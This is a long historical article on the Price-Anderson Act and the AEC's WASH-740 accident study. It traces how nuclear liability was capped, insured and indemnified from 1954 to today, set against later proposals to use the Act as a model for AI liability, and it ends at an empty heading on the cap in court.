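# WASH-740, the Price-Anderson Act and AI liability

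## Why private reactors could not be fully insured, 1954 to 1956

The Price-Anderson Act is a 1957 US law that sets out who pays for damage from a nuclear accident. It capped the nuclear industry's liability, required owners of large reactors to carry private insurance, and committed the government to pay for damage above that insurance. In the same year, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and licensed nuclear power, published WASH-740, a study of the worst accident a large reactor could have. Between 2024 and 2026, several writers used the Act as a model for artificial intelligence (AI) liability and insurance. How well the model fits AI depends partly on the problem Congress was trying to solve, which developed between 1954 and 1956.

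### The gap left by the 1954 Act

The question of insurance hardly arose before 1954 because the government owned the reactors and the fuel and bore its own losses. It also often indemnified the contractors that ran its plants, promising to pay damages they might owe. *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act* (Brown, 2021), prepared for a group of nuclear contractors, traces the practice to the wartime atomic bomb project, when no insurer would cover such risks.

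The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build, own and run reactors under an AEC licence. The government kept ownership of the fuel and leased it to companies, which had to hold the United States harmless for any damage the fuel caused. A utility with a reactor would therefore bear a risk that the government had been taking on for its own contractors.

Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, testified in 1954 before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose members came from both houses of Congress and oversaw the field. He said that damage could "exceed the corporate assets of any given contractor or insurance company." He was referring to third-party liability, the duty to pay for harm to people outside the firm and its contracts, in this case the public around the plant. McCune wanted companies to buy whatever private insurance they could find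 and the government to provide for the rest.

Congress did not address liability in the 1954 Act. The committee had no data on it, a study would have delayed the bill, and no private reactor would run for years. In *Nuclear Power* (1973), Harold Green, an AEC lawyer who helped draft the Act, also recalled a tacit understanding that nobody would bring up liability, for fear that public alarm would defeat the bill. Both explanations may be true. Green found only one mention of the problem in the Act's published record, by General Electric's witness.

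### What made the risk hard to insure

Insurers could not apply any step of their usual method to reactors. An insurer usually bases a premium on how often past losses happened and how much they cost, then adds a margin. It then sells enough policies that the premiums from all policyholders cover the losses of the few who have them.

Insurers had no record of losses to work from. According to the AEC's minutes of a 1956 meeting, its general counsel, William Mitchell, explained that a catastrophe was so remote that nobody could calculate its probability or extent. The possible loss was also enormous. A running reactor accumulates fission products, the intensely radioactive remains of split atoms, and the harm from a release would depend on how much escaped, which way the wind blew and who lived downwind.

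Insurers also had very few plants across which to spread the cost. In *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard*, a 1959 paper for actuaries, Butler expected the larger of the two liability pools to collect between $500,000 and $1 million in premiums that year. That pool could lose $46.5 million on a single reactor, equal to roughly fifty to ninety years of premiums at that rate.

Butler adds that claims might emerge slowly, since a cancer such as leukaemia can appear long after exposure. One accident would also lead to claims on many policies at once, and the same insurer might cover the reactor's owner, the factory next door and the houses downwind. Insurers therefore excluded nuclear damage from their ordinary policies. By 1968, according to McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance*, almost every kind of policy had such an exclusion, including the standard homeowner's policy.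 This let insurers commit more money to reactors, but it left householders with no cover of their own against contamination, so they would have to claim against whoever was liable.

A company liable for a reactor accident might not have been able to pay for the damage. Lawyers and economists call a firm judgment-proof when it has too few assets to cover the damages it might owe. Such a firm has too little reason to take care, because the victims bear any loss beyond its net worth. Even the biggest companies in the industry could not have covered a large enough accident, but they were still cautious because they had large existing businesses to lose. Willis Gale, chairman of the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison, saw no sound basis for risking the company's solvency. Charles Weaver of Westinghouse would not rule out "a great enough fool aided by a great enough conspiracy of circumstances."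 A thinly funded company set up to run one reactor would have had much less to lose, and its neighbours could have collected much less from it after an accident. Brown reports a similar modern worry that, without indemnity, the government might be left with less competent, "judgment-proof" contractors.

### The insurers' answer

In March 1955 the AEC finished clearing ten insurance executives to study its secret records and visit its plants. In their preliminary report in June, the executives treated physical damage to the reactor as manageable, much like damage to a boiler. They worried most about claims from the public. The insurers were already relying on the regulator to make the risk tolerable, and they set a condition, calling it "absolutely necessary" that an expert committee go on reviewing reactor safety and that the AEC license only plants that met stringent standards.

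Butler recalls that companies were asking for $50 million to $100 million of liability cover when a $5 million policy was considered large and the whole market, at home and abroad, could probably carry no more than $20 million on any one risk. On 24 October 1955 the executives told the AEC that insurers could probably write $25 million for each plant.

To offer more coverage, insurers organised pools, in which each insurer takes a fixed share of a risk too large for any one of them. By May 1956, stock companies, owned by shareholders, had formed one pool for property damage and another for liability, and mutual companies, owned by policyholders, had formed a third for both. Together the insurers expected to offer about $60 million to $65 million per plant. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million.

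Members of a pool insured "severally, not jointly," in the words McClure quotes, so each owed only its stated percentage and did not have to cover the share of a member that failed. The stock pools asked for a minimum commitment of $25,000 per company, and 138 companies joined the liability pool at the start. Butler explains that the nuclear pools took all of their members' reactor business because earlier American pools had let members choose which risks to hand over, and had lost money when members handed over the ones they did not want. About 30 per cent of the liability capacity came from reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy to pass on part of a risk.

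These arrangements let insurers share a loss but did little to help them price one. The $60 million was the amount that a few hundred companies were willing to put at stake, and nobody had derived it from the likely cost of an accident. The insurers openly regarded a catastrophe above that sum as beyond their obligations, and according to Butler they never opposed a government indemnity on top of their own layer. They objected only to the government selling cover within that layer.

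### Four designs for the rest

People disagreed at first about whether the gap was urgent. In January 1956 a panel appointed by the Joint Committee and led by the newspaper publisher Robert McKinney thought it would be at least two or three years before a lack of insurance delayed anyone. It called a federal insurance programme a threat to private enterprise and a last resort. Consolidated Edison of New York had told Congress in 1955 that it would start its reactor without waiting for a solution. But at a closed seminar in March 1956 its president, Hudson Searing, said the company would still build the reactor but would not fuel it until someone had solved the insurance problem. Philip Sporn of American Gas and Electric explained that insurers would not cover reactors fully without operating experience, which utilities would not provide until they had cover.

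Discussion had mostly been about shielding companies until that month, when a report by the lawyer Arthur Murphy for the industry's trade association helped to widen it. Murphy argued that a government that sponsored nuclear power should also make sure injured members of the public were compensated.

The AEC wanted an unlimited indemnity above whatever private insurance a plant could buy. Its staff thought any ceiling would be arbitrary and might leave the public undercompensated, and the AEC's commissioners approved the plan. But Green quotes an AEC official who testified that the aim was to remove a "roadblock" for industry, and that the agency had not seen the bill as disaster insurance for the public. The draft withheld the indemnity for losses caused by the protected company's own bad faith, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. This exclusion would have given companies some reason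 to avoid such conduct, but it would have left the victims of that conduct with less money available to pay their claims than victims of other accidents.

The Bureau of the Budget, the President's budget office, preferred reinsurance, in which private insurers would sell the extra cover and the government would back them, as in a flood bill then before Congress. The Bureau also disliked the AEC's plan to charge each licensee a token $100, on the grounds that free protection is a subsidy. The AEC answered that it could not put a price on a risk that nobody could estimate, but then agreed to add a "reasonable" annual charge. It also included reinsurance in its bill as an alternative, though it plainly did not want it. The committee chose indemnity because the insurers opposed reinsurance and nobody opposed indemnity.

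Representative Sterling Cole's bill of March 1956 proposed a limit of liability, the most that all liable parties together would have to pay for one accident. The limit was twice the original capital cost of the plant, and a federal court would divide the money if claims exceeded it. Some lawyers doubted that this was constitutional. The formula was also odd because the cost of building a plant has little to do with how many people live near it.

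Senator Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman and a former insurance agent, combined the indemnity with a cap on liability, and Representative Melvin Price introduced a matching bill in the House. The government would pay up to $500 million above the private insurance, and total liability would be limited to the two sums combined. If damages exceeded that limit, Congress could consider voting more money, but otherwise the claimants would share the available money.

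### Where the $500 million came from

James Ramey, the committee's staff director, suggested the $500 million figure to Anderson because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. It was not based on any estimate of damage. *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act* (Johnson 1990) reports a slightly different account from Johnson's 1983 interview with Ramey, in which the figure was a "cut it down the middle" compromise between people in industry who wanted unlimited indemnity and people in Congress who wanted none. Anderson's reasons were political. He doubted that Congress would pass a "blank check", and he warned that an industry unhappy with $500 million might get nothing.

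Anderson had already made the number public when the hearings opened on 15 May 1956. At the hearings, Willard Libby, a chemist and AEC commissioner, gave the committee estimates of the property damage if a reactor released all the fission products built up over 100 days at full power. On 13 June the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Fields, sent the committee figures for larger plants. Libby had given reactor sizes in thermal kilowatts, which measure heat output. Fields used electrical kilowatts and assumed that four thermal kilowatts produced one electrical kilowatt. The table converts both sets of figures to the same unit.

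| Source | Heat output (kW) | Electrical output (kW) | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libby, May 1956 | 10,000 | 2,500 | $5–24 million |
| Libby, May 1956 | 100,000 | 25,000 | $50–200 million |
| Fields, June 1956 | 400,000 | 100,000 | $130–600 million |
| Fields, June 1956 | 800,000 | 200,000 | $180–900 million |

Anderson used Libby's numbers to argue for a ceiling on the indemnity. He asked why the AEC could not accept one if the damage came to $200 million at most, and whether $500 million on top of the insurers' $60 million would not be fairly complete cover. Libby realized that he had undercut the AEC's case for unlimited indemnity, and said only that he was not sure his figures were the upper limit.

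They were not, even by the AEC's own figures a month later. The three large power stations then planned or under construction had electrical outputs of 90,000, 200,000 and 265,000 kilowatts. Libby's bigger reactor was little more than a quarter the size of the smallest of these. For a plant of 200,000 kilowatts, Fields's upper estimate was $900 million, which was $340 million more than the whole $560 million. His letter seems to have had no effect.

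Anderson also had reason to know that much higher guesses existed. Green reprints an exchange from the hearings in which Anderson and an insurance witness, Charles Haugh, agreed they had probably seen the same unpublished estimate. Anderson said it put the damage at up to $5 billion and called it "a composite of a hundred guesses." Nobody would put its basis on the record. WASH-740, whose worst case included $7 billion of property damage, did not appear until March 1957, so it cannot have been the source of the $500 million figure.

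### Holifield's dissent and the failure of the bill

The Joint Committee approved the Price-Anderson bill in June 1956 over one written dissent. Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, argued that it would let private companies take undue risks with public safety. His objection was about moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else bears the loss. If the "hardheaded insurance companies", whose business was judging risk, would not cover a reactor in full, he saw no reason for Congress to gamble with the lives of people living near one.

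The private layer partly met this objection, because insurers with $60 million at stake had reason to watch a plant. Butler describes the pools' joint inspections. But once damages exceeded that layer, the industry would have paid nothing more, and Holifield had the largest accidents in mind.

The industry replied that nobody would build without the bill. In 1956 Time reported that companies had committed more than $150 million to five atomic power plants, but that no private plant was under construction and liability insurance was the big obstacle. Most of the testimony for this claim came from companies that stood to gain from the bill, and Consolidated Edison hardened its position only after Price and Cole had introduced their first bills. But the AEC also expected delay, and by every estimate the possible damage exceeded the $60 million of available insurance.

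Holifield could accept the industry's claim and still oppose the Price-Anderson indemnity bill, because he wanted the government to build the reactors itself, on isolated sites. He and Senator Albert Gore had a bill before Congress to do this. The Senate passed it on 12 July, but the Eisenhower administration opposed it, and on 24 July the House voted 203 to 191 to send it back to committee. The Democratic leaders responded by declining to call up the indemnity bill, which the administration badly wanted. President Eisenhower wrote to both houses urging quick action, but the session ended without a vote. By the 1960s, Johnson notes, Holifield had become a defender of the Price-Anderson Act, apparently persuaded that the industry had acted responsibly.

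## What WASH-740 calculated and what it changed

In July 1956, as the indemnity bill stalled, Senator Anderson asked the AEC for a full estimate of the damage a runaway reactor could do, with every assumption explained. Harold Price, who ran the AEC's civilian reactor division (and was not the congressman behind the bill), had a plan for the estimate by mid-August. According to *Controlling the Atom*, the official history of early nuclear regulation (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), he and his deputy warned that on many crucial points they could "do little more than make intelligent guesses."

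The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory, which nine universities ran under contract to the agency. Kenneth Downes, a Brookhaven engineer, directed it. The commissioners received the report, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, on 15 March 1957, ten days before Congress reopened hearings on indemnity. It is better known by its document number, WASH-740.

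### The assumed accident

Downes's team imagined a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat and 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity, five times the size of the larger reactor in Libby's 1956 testimony. It had a pressure-resistant containment building and stood on a site with a 2,000-foot boundary, near a large body of water and about thirty miles from a major city. They assumed the accident happened after 180 days of operation, when the fuel would hold almost its full stock of fission products.

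A reactor cannot explode like an atomic bomb, and an explosion big enough to wreck one would do little direct harm to people outside the site. The danger to them came from escaping fission products, of which iodine and strontium were the most dangerous to the body. WASH-740 therefore ignored damage to the plant and injuries to its staff, and considered three sizes of release. In the mildest case, the fission products left the core but the containment building held all of them. In the next, all the xenon, krypton, bromine and iodine escaped into the air, along with 1 per cent of the strontium. In the worst, half of all the fission products escaped.

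For each release into the open air, the team worked through four kinds of weather (dry or rainy, by day or by night) and two assumptions about the size of the particles in the cloud. Rain, for example, brings more of the material down near the plant and leaves less to fall farther away. They then had to decide what exposure would kill or injure a person, and how much contamination would make land, crops or buildings unusable or expensive to clean. With those levels they could estimate the casualties and the cost. Mazuzan and Walker give these ranges for harm to the public:

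| Release | Deaths | Injuries | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the containment building | None likely | None likely | Evacuation and lost use of land |
| Volatile products and 1% of strontium | 2–900 | 10–13,000 | $0–205,000 |
| Half of all fission products | 0–3,400 | 0–43,000 | $500,000–$7 billion |

The $205,000 is hard to square with 13,000 injuries and may be a misprint.

Most later accounts give only the highest figures: 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. But every case in the bottom row assumes the same size of release. Differences in weather and particle size alone raised the result from no deaths to 3,400 and multiplied the property damage by 14,000. Nuclear Monitor (2007), a campaigning newsletter, reports the study's upper figure for the contaminated area as 150,000 square miles, nearly the area of California.

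Where the WASH-740 team was very unsure of a value, it chose one on the pessimistic side. It still wrote that a worse combination of weather and other conditions could cause more than $7 billion in damage, and it declined to set an upper limit.

### How likely it was

Those figures do not account for the probability of the accident, which the team tried to estimate separately in three ways. Operating experience was little help because reactors had an excellent safety record since 1942 but had not run long enough to yield reliable statistics. The team also could not calculate the probability from the chances of each part failing, because nobody knew those chances. For instance, years of radiation might weaken a reactor's materials, and engineers did not yet understand the conditions under which uranium or zirconium might react explosively with water.

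That left expert opinion. Some experts thought such a number impossible to calculate, and others worried that giving one would suggest more knowledge than they had. A few were willing to guess. They put the chance of serious core damage with nothing escaping the reactor vessel at between one in 100 and one in 10,000 per reactor per year. They put the chance of a release that escaped the vessel but not the containment building at one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and the chance of a major release to the outside at one in 100,000 to one in a billion.

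Writers still quote that last range accurately, but it covers any major release. The hypothetical accident that killed 3,400 people would have required bad weather as well. The team also warned that the experts' numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact."

WASH-740 still used these estimates for one calculation. It took the most pessimistic, a one in 100,000 chance of an accident per reactor per year, and assumed that 100 reactors were running and that each accident would kill 3,000 people. That works out to one accident in a thousand years, or an average of three deaths a year, which gave each American about a one in 50 million chance of dying this way in any year. The chance of dying in a car accident was about one in 5,000.

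### A small average loss that nobody could insure

The same calculation for money gives an expected loss of $70,000 per reactor per year if the annual chance of a $7 billion accident is one in 100,000, and $7 if it is one in a billion. These figures are rough, since claims for deaths and injuries would add to them and most major releases would do less than $7 billion of damage. A large power station could afford $70,000 a year. In February 1957 the insurance pools quoted provisional premiums of $250,000 a year for Commonwealth Edison's Dresden plant in Illinois and $130,000 for the Yankee Atomic plant in Massachusetts. They offered no more than about $60 million of liability cover per plant.

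Capital was a bigger obstacle than the average cost. An insurer collecting $70,000 a year from each of 100 reactors would take in $7 million a year and need a thousand years to save $7 billion. The accident could happen in the first year, so somebody had to be able to pay the whole sum from the start.

The other obstacle was that nobody knew the odds of a major release. The experts' highest estimate was ten thousand times their lowest, so a premium that was right for one would be far too high or too low for the other. The insurance pools charged less for each further slice of cover, but for a power reactor they never charged less than $1,000 a year per million dollars. Leaving aside expenses and profit, an insurer breaks even at that rate if it loses the full million once in a thousand years. The most pessimistic expert expected a major release only a hundredth as often. At the pools' minimum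 rate, $7 billion of cover would have cost $7 million a year for each reactor, if anyone had been willing to sell it. The pools also promised to recalculate the premiums after ten years and return a large part of them if losses stayed low, which suggests that they had little confidence in their prices.

### The 1957 hearings and the passage of the Act

WASH-740 appeared too late to be the source of the $500 million figure. Anderson kept that figure after the study arrived, although its worst-case estimate was more than twelve times the $560 million then on offer. Mazuzan and Walker point out that the findings, if anything, supported the AEC's original plan for unlimited indemnity. But the AEC had given up on that plan in 1956, when its commissioners decided that getting a bill passed was more important than getting a particular one.

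The new hearings ran from 25 to 27 March, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published the record as *Governmental Indemnity and Reactor Safety* (1957). Lewis Strauss, the AEC's chairman, opened by discussing WASH-740 at length. He stressed that experts thought a major accident extremely unlikely, and argued that the study showed why Congress should pass the indemnity bill.

The next day Francis McCune of General Electric gave the committee a more pressing reason to pass the bill. If Congress did not pass it that session, he said, his company would stop work on the Dresden plant, and clauses in all its other civilian nuclear contracts would halt that work too. Congressman James Van Zandt concluded that "this committee has the ball and we have to carry it." Most of the remaining witnesses talked about the cost of premiums. In *Containing the Atom*, the sequel to the earlier history,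 Walker (1992) calls the study's effect on the committee's deliberations slight, and the testimony supports him.

A dispute about one reactor did more to change the bill. In the summer of 1956 the AEC had approved construction of an experimental type of reactor 29 miles from Detroit, although its own outside advisers had warned the year before that no experiment had yet shown the design to be safe. Anderson responded with three amendments. They made the advisers' group, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, permanent by law and gave it the job of reviewing every power reactor. They also required the AEC to publish the committee's reports and required a public hearing on every application. The insurance pools and General Electric supported him. The AEC disliked the amendments but accepted them to get the indemnity, which protected companies from the largest claims.

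WASH-740 did give Chet Holifield, again the committee's only dissenter, better material for his argument. He argued that in the study's worst case the government could face a liability of several billion dollars. The bill limited the indemnity to $500 million, so the liability could reach billions only if Congress later voted to pay the rest, which the bill invited it to consider. On the House floor he proposed an amendment to bar the AEC from licensing any reactor that the safeguards committee had reported against. The amendment failed overwhelmingly. The House had trouble keeping a quorum during the two-hour debate, then passed the bill on a voice vote. Eisenhower signed it on 2 September 1957.

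### The update that the AEC did not publish

The Act covered only reactors licensed within ten years of its passage, so by 1964 the AEC was considering an extension. At a hearing that year Holifield asked, almost in passing, whether the AEC would update WASH-740 first. The AEC agreed, and Downes again led the work at Brookhaven. Some AEC officials expected more comforting results, because engineers had learned a good deal since 1957 and added new safety systems.

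But reactors had also grown. Downes's team modelled a plant of 1,000 electrical megawatts, at least five times the size of the one in WASH-740. They assumed that the core melted, the safety systems failed and the containment building had a large hole. One early estimate was that up to 45,000 people could die. The team soon decided to leave out casualties because they considered them too uncertain and too likely to cause an emotional reaction. By January 1965 they estimated $17 billion in damage, with significant contamination over 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres.

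Short histories tend to be unclear about attempts to update WASH-740. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*, for example, attributes 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion of damage to "an updated 1965 issue" of the report. The AEC never issued an update, and Brookhaven dropped the 45,000-death figure before finishing its draft.

Every way of presenting the results was awkward for the AEC. If it assumed that the containment building would hold, the damage outside would be so small that the Act would look unnecessary. Assuming that the building would fail would give a frightening damage estimate to opponents of nuclear power, especially the coal industry, which was already attacking the Act as a subsidy.

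Clifford Beck, the AEC official in charge, hoped that a better estimate of the odds would help. He hired the Planning Research Corporation, which looked at about 1,500 reactor-years of American experience. Its analysts could be 95 per cent confident only that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor per year. If the yearly chance is *p*, the chance of getting through 1,500 reactor-years without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)^1500, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about one in 500. The analysts believed the real chance was smaller, but they lacked the data to show it. At one in 500, WASH-740's $7 billion loss would average $14 million per reactor per year, 200 times the highest figure from the experts' guesses in 1957.

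Industry representatives who saw the drafts urged the AEC not to publish them. One commissioner, the lawyer John Palfrey, disagreed at first. The AEC was considering whether to allow reactors in cities while also asking Congress to protect the companies that built them, and he thought withholding the study would make this look even worse. He later went along with his colleagues. In June 1965 the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, sent the Joint Committee a two-page letter. He wrote that major accidents had become less likely, that the consequences could be "substantially more" than in WASH-740, and that both points strengthened the case for extending the Act. When an anti-nuclear campaigner asked for the study, Palfrey replied that "no new report is in existence or contemplated." Soon afterwards, Congress extended the Act for ten years.

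The statements in Seaborg's letter were accurate, but it left out the $17 billion figure, which was thirty times the money available under the Act and the most useful number for anyone deciding whether to keep the cap. Walker concludes that the AEC let its wish to promote nuclear power compromise its work as a regulator.

### Was the worst case too extreme?

The industry also objected to the method. Harold Vann, who chaired the reactor safety committee of the industry's trade association, asked what use the update would be if its assumptions "depart so far from reality as to make the analytical results meaningless." William Cottrell of Oak Ridge National Laboratory complained that Brookhaven had ignored experiments suggesting that fewer fission products would escape. Downes replied that he had been asked for the worst imaginable accident, which he defined as the most pessimistic one "that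 cannot be shown false." He said that a hole in the containment building was entirely conceivable and that he knew of no experiment showing the consequences would be much smaller.

For the purpose of the Act, Downes had the better argument. The indemnity would matter only if the safety systems failed, so an estimate that assumed they worked would have been no use in deciding how large the indemnity should be. But a worst-case estimate is a poor guide to the danger of living near a reactor, and many people read WASH-740 as a guide to that danger. In the mid-1970s, Time magazine wrote that the study had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument had.

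In 1972 the AEC started a study that would estimate the odds of an accident as well. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it in 1975, after the AEC was abolished, as the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400. Using methods that the Defense Department and NASA had developed, Rasmussen's team traced the chains of failures that could melt a core and release radioactivity, and estimated how likely they were. With 100 reactors running, they put the average person's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion per year. Downes's team had estimated one in 50 million for the same number of reactors, a hundred times higher.

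Rasmussen's team wrote that earlier studies had "deliberately maximized" the consequences, but their own worst case was very similar. The *Introductory Note* by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group, lists it as 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 cases of radiation sickness. The study's reassurance came mostly from the low odds it gave such an accident. Nobody could check those odds against experience, because no American commercial plant had yet had a large release. The team thought its probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. A later review judged this too confident, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

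The cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident suggests that WASH-740's dollar estimates were plausible. In December 2016 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry put the total at ¥21.5 trillion, or nearly $190 billion at the time, and it has since raised the figure. About ¥8 trillion was for dealing with the wrecked plant, a cost that Brookhaven left out. The rest came to nearly $120 billion. In 2016 prices, WASH-740's $7 billion is about $60 billion, and the unpublished $17 billion is about $130 billion. The comparison is loose, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima and each was much larger than the one in WASH-740. But far less than half of their fission products escaped, and nobody died of acute radiation sickness.

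## How the Price-Anderson Act divides the cost of an accident

Under the 1957 Act, the damaged plant's insurers paid the public's claims first, and the government's indemnity then covered further claims, up to a combined total of $560 million. That is about $5 billion in 2019 prices, according to *The Price-Anderson Act*, a 2021 report by Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

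Congress has since replaced the government's layer, for large power reactors, with money from the reactor owners. The total has passed $16 billion.

### From federal money to the industry's own

Private insurance began to replace government indemnity in 1965, when insurers were preparing to offer more than $60 million per plant. Congress extended the Act to 1977 and provided that each extra dollar of private cover would replace a dollar of indemnity. This saved the government money but did not increase the amount available to victims, because the cap stayed at $560 million.

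In 1975 Congress added the retrospective premium, which the owner of every large reactor must pay only if an accident at any plant exhausts that plant's own insurance. The premium was initially $5 million per reactor. In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor. The premiums and $160 million of insurance then added up to the old $560 million cap, which effectively ended federal indemnity for large reactors. From then on the cap rose with each new reactor. Congress also promised in 1975 to take whatever action it thought necessary if damages ever exceeded the cap.

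The largest increase came in 1988, when Congress raised the retrospective premium to $63 million per reactor. Brown puts the cap at about $715 million before that change and $7.3 billion after it. Congress also limited what owners could owe in a year to $10 million per reactor, to protect their finances. It raised that limit to $15 million in 2005 and tied it to inflation.

The 2005 amendments extended the Act to the end of 2025, and a 2024 spending law extended it to 31 December 2065. The expiry date applies only to bringing new reactors into the scheme. Reactors already covered stay covered for as long as they operate, so the Act's several lapses, including two between 2002 and 2005, did not affect existing plants.

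### Today's layers

According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site must now carry $500 million of private liability insurance, at an average premium of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. American Nuclear Insurers, the only nuclear liability pool today, writes all these policies. Its members keep about two-thirds of the risk and pass the rest to reinsurers. The pool's *Insurance* describes the $500 million as a single limit for the lifetime of the policy, so money spent on one accident is not available for the next.

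Reactor owners next pay retrospective premiums of up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors. One of the 95, San Onofre 1 in California, no longer runs but is still included. If a court finds that claims may exceed the available money, the owners can also owe a 5 per cent surcharge. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total of the layers at about $16.3 billion.

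Reactor owners pay most of that money only after an accident. The eCFR's *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* therefore requires each owner to show every year that it could pay, for instance with a bond, a letter of credit or evidence of enough cash flow. If an owner defaults, the NRC may pay on its behalf, take a lien on its property and eventually end its licence. No owner can owe more than about $24.7 million per reactor in a year. Arceneaux and colleagues found that owners could afford between $20 million and $50 million, but that above $50 million smaller companies and those with several reactors might be unable to pay.

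Reactors below 100 megawatts of electrical output are still under something close to the 1957 arrangement. They owe no retrospective premiums and carry at most $74 million of insurance. The government covers the rest, up to a total of $560 million, which Congress has never adjusted for inflation. The Congressional Research Service interprets the law as allowing one $74 million policy to cover a plant of six 77-megawatt NuScale reactors, although together they would produce 462 megawatts.

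### A $5 billion accident and a $50 billion accident

When plant owners apply to renew their licences, they estimate what very severe accidents would cost. Arceneaux and colleagues collected the most extreme estimates of economic damage outside the plant, which ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The table divides the costs of two accidents of roughly those sizes, assuming each involves one large reactor and all of the damage leads to valid claims.

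| Who pays | $5 billion accident | $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| The site's insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Owners of the 95 reactors | $4.5 billion | $15.0 billion |
| The same owners, through the 5% surcharge | Nothing | $0.8 billion |
| Nobody, unless Congress votes the money | Nothing | $33.7 billion |

In the smaller accident, owners would owe about $47 million for each reactor, which they could pay in two yearly instalments. The charge for the damaged reactor would be the same as for any other. A company with ten reactors would owe $474 million, even if nothing was wrong with any of them.

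The larger accident would use up every layer. If Congress voted no extra money, victims would receive about 33 cents for each dollar of damage. They would also have to wait, because the yearly limit would spread the owners' payments over seven years. Once payments reached 15 per cent of the cap, about $2.4 billion, a federal court would have to approve a plan for dividing the rest. The plan would have to set money aside for illnesses that had not yet appeared. The Act sets out a procedure for asking Congress for more money but does not name a source of funds.

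The Congressional Research Service calculates that simultaneous releases from three reactors at one site, as at Fukushima, would raise the cap to $47.8 billion, because every owner could owe three sets of premiums.

### When victims must prove fault

The 1957 Act left the rules of liability to the states, and in many of them a victim would have had to prove that the reactor's operator was negligent. That could have been very hard after a reactor accident, since the best evidence might lie inside a wrecked and radioactive building. Many accounts of the Act wrongly say that it made operators strictly liable in 1957, meaning liable whether or not they were at fault.

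Congress addressed the problem nine years later with *Public Law 89-645* (1966), which allowed the AEC to write a waiver of defences into insurance policies and indemnity agreements. Under the waiver, companies give up in advance the right to argue that they were not at fault, that the victim was careless, that they are immune as a charity or government body, or that a victim who sued within three years of discovering the harm was too late. The law originally limited this last concession to suits brought within ten years of the accident, after which companies could rely on state time limits. A victim still has to prove the injury or damage, its cost, and that the release caused it.

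The waiver applies only to an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The NRC must find both that a substantial amount of radiation or radioactive material escaped the site and that it has caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage to people or property outside it. No court can review that decision. In 1980 the NRC decided that even the Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania, the worst at any American power plant, did not qualify. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* compares the Act to no-fault car insurance, which is accurate only for accidents the NRC has put in this category.

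For any other accident, liability still depends in large part on state law, though courts disagree about how much. In the Three Mile Island litigation, a federal appeals court held that federal limits on radiation exposure set the standard of care, so a company that kept within them had met its duty. In 2024 another appeals court held that state law can set the standard, in the case of two women who say that radioactive waste near a St. Louis creek gave them cancer. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in May 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case involving St. Louis contamination* (2026), so following federal safety rules may not be a complete defence everywhere.

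Channelling directs all claims, or their cost, to one party. International nuclear treaties generally allow victims to sue only the operator, who is strictly liable. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) contrasts this with the American system, which is built on state tort law. An American victim can sue the company that designed the reactor or supplied a faulty valve, but the operator's insurance, the retrospective premiums and any federal indemnity pay on behalf of whoever is liable. Since 1957, this coverage has extended to anyone liable, whether or not the NRC calls the accident extraordinary. It protects suppliers such as General Electric without requiring each to insure separately against the same accident.

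### The contractors the government still indemnifies

The phase-out of federal indemnity did not apply to companies that run nuclear sites, such as weapons plants, for the Department of Energy. The government indemnifies them for up to $16.6 billion per accident, and the department can cover all of their liability. Since 1988, the department has had to include the indemnity in every contract that involves nuclear risk.

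The indemnity for Department of Energy contractors is the part of the Act with the most obvious moral hazard. Before the 1988 extension, Congress considered excluding gross negligence and wilful misconduct but decided against it, and a House attempt to make contractors more accountable failed in 2005. Instead, the department can fine contractors for breaking safety rules, and individual employees can face criminal penalties. A non-profit contractor's fines cannot exceed the fees it earns under the contract. Brown records one settlement of about $78 million over the department's uranium plant at Fernald, Ohio, more than all the claims and legal costs from Three Mile Island.

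The indemnity can also cover companies that never had a government contract. From 1942 the chemical company Mallinckrodt processed uranium in St. Louis for the government, which signed a Price-Anderson indemnity with it in 1962. Later that decade another company, Cotter, bought some of the leftover radioactive material. People who said the material had harmed them sued Cotter in 2012. Cotter settled and asked the government to reimburse it, but a trial court dismissed the claim.

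The federal appeals court reversed that decision. Judge Taranto (2025), in *Cotter Corp., N.S.L. v. United States*, relied on the 1957 definition of those indemnified, which includes "any other person who may be liable for public liability." The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Federal Circuit Broadly Interprets Indemnity Provisions in the Price-Anderson Act* explains that the court rejected requirements that a company have its own contract with the government and that the harm come from the period when the contract was being performed. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Passes on US Challenge to Nuclear Indemnification Ruling* (2026). Cotter was not a party to the indemnity, which was signed in 1962, but made its claim against the government sixty years later. About $15 million is at stake, and the lower court still has to decide whether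 Cotter gets it.

### The cap in court

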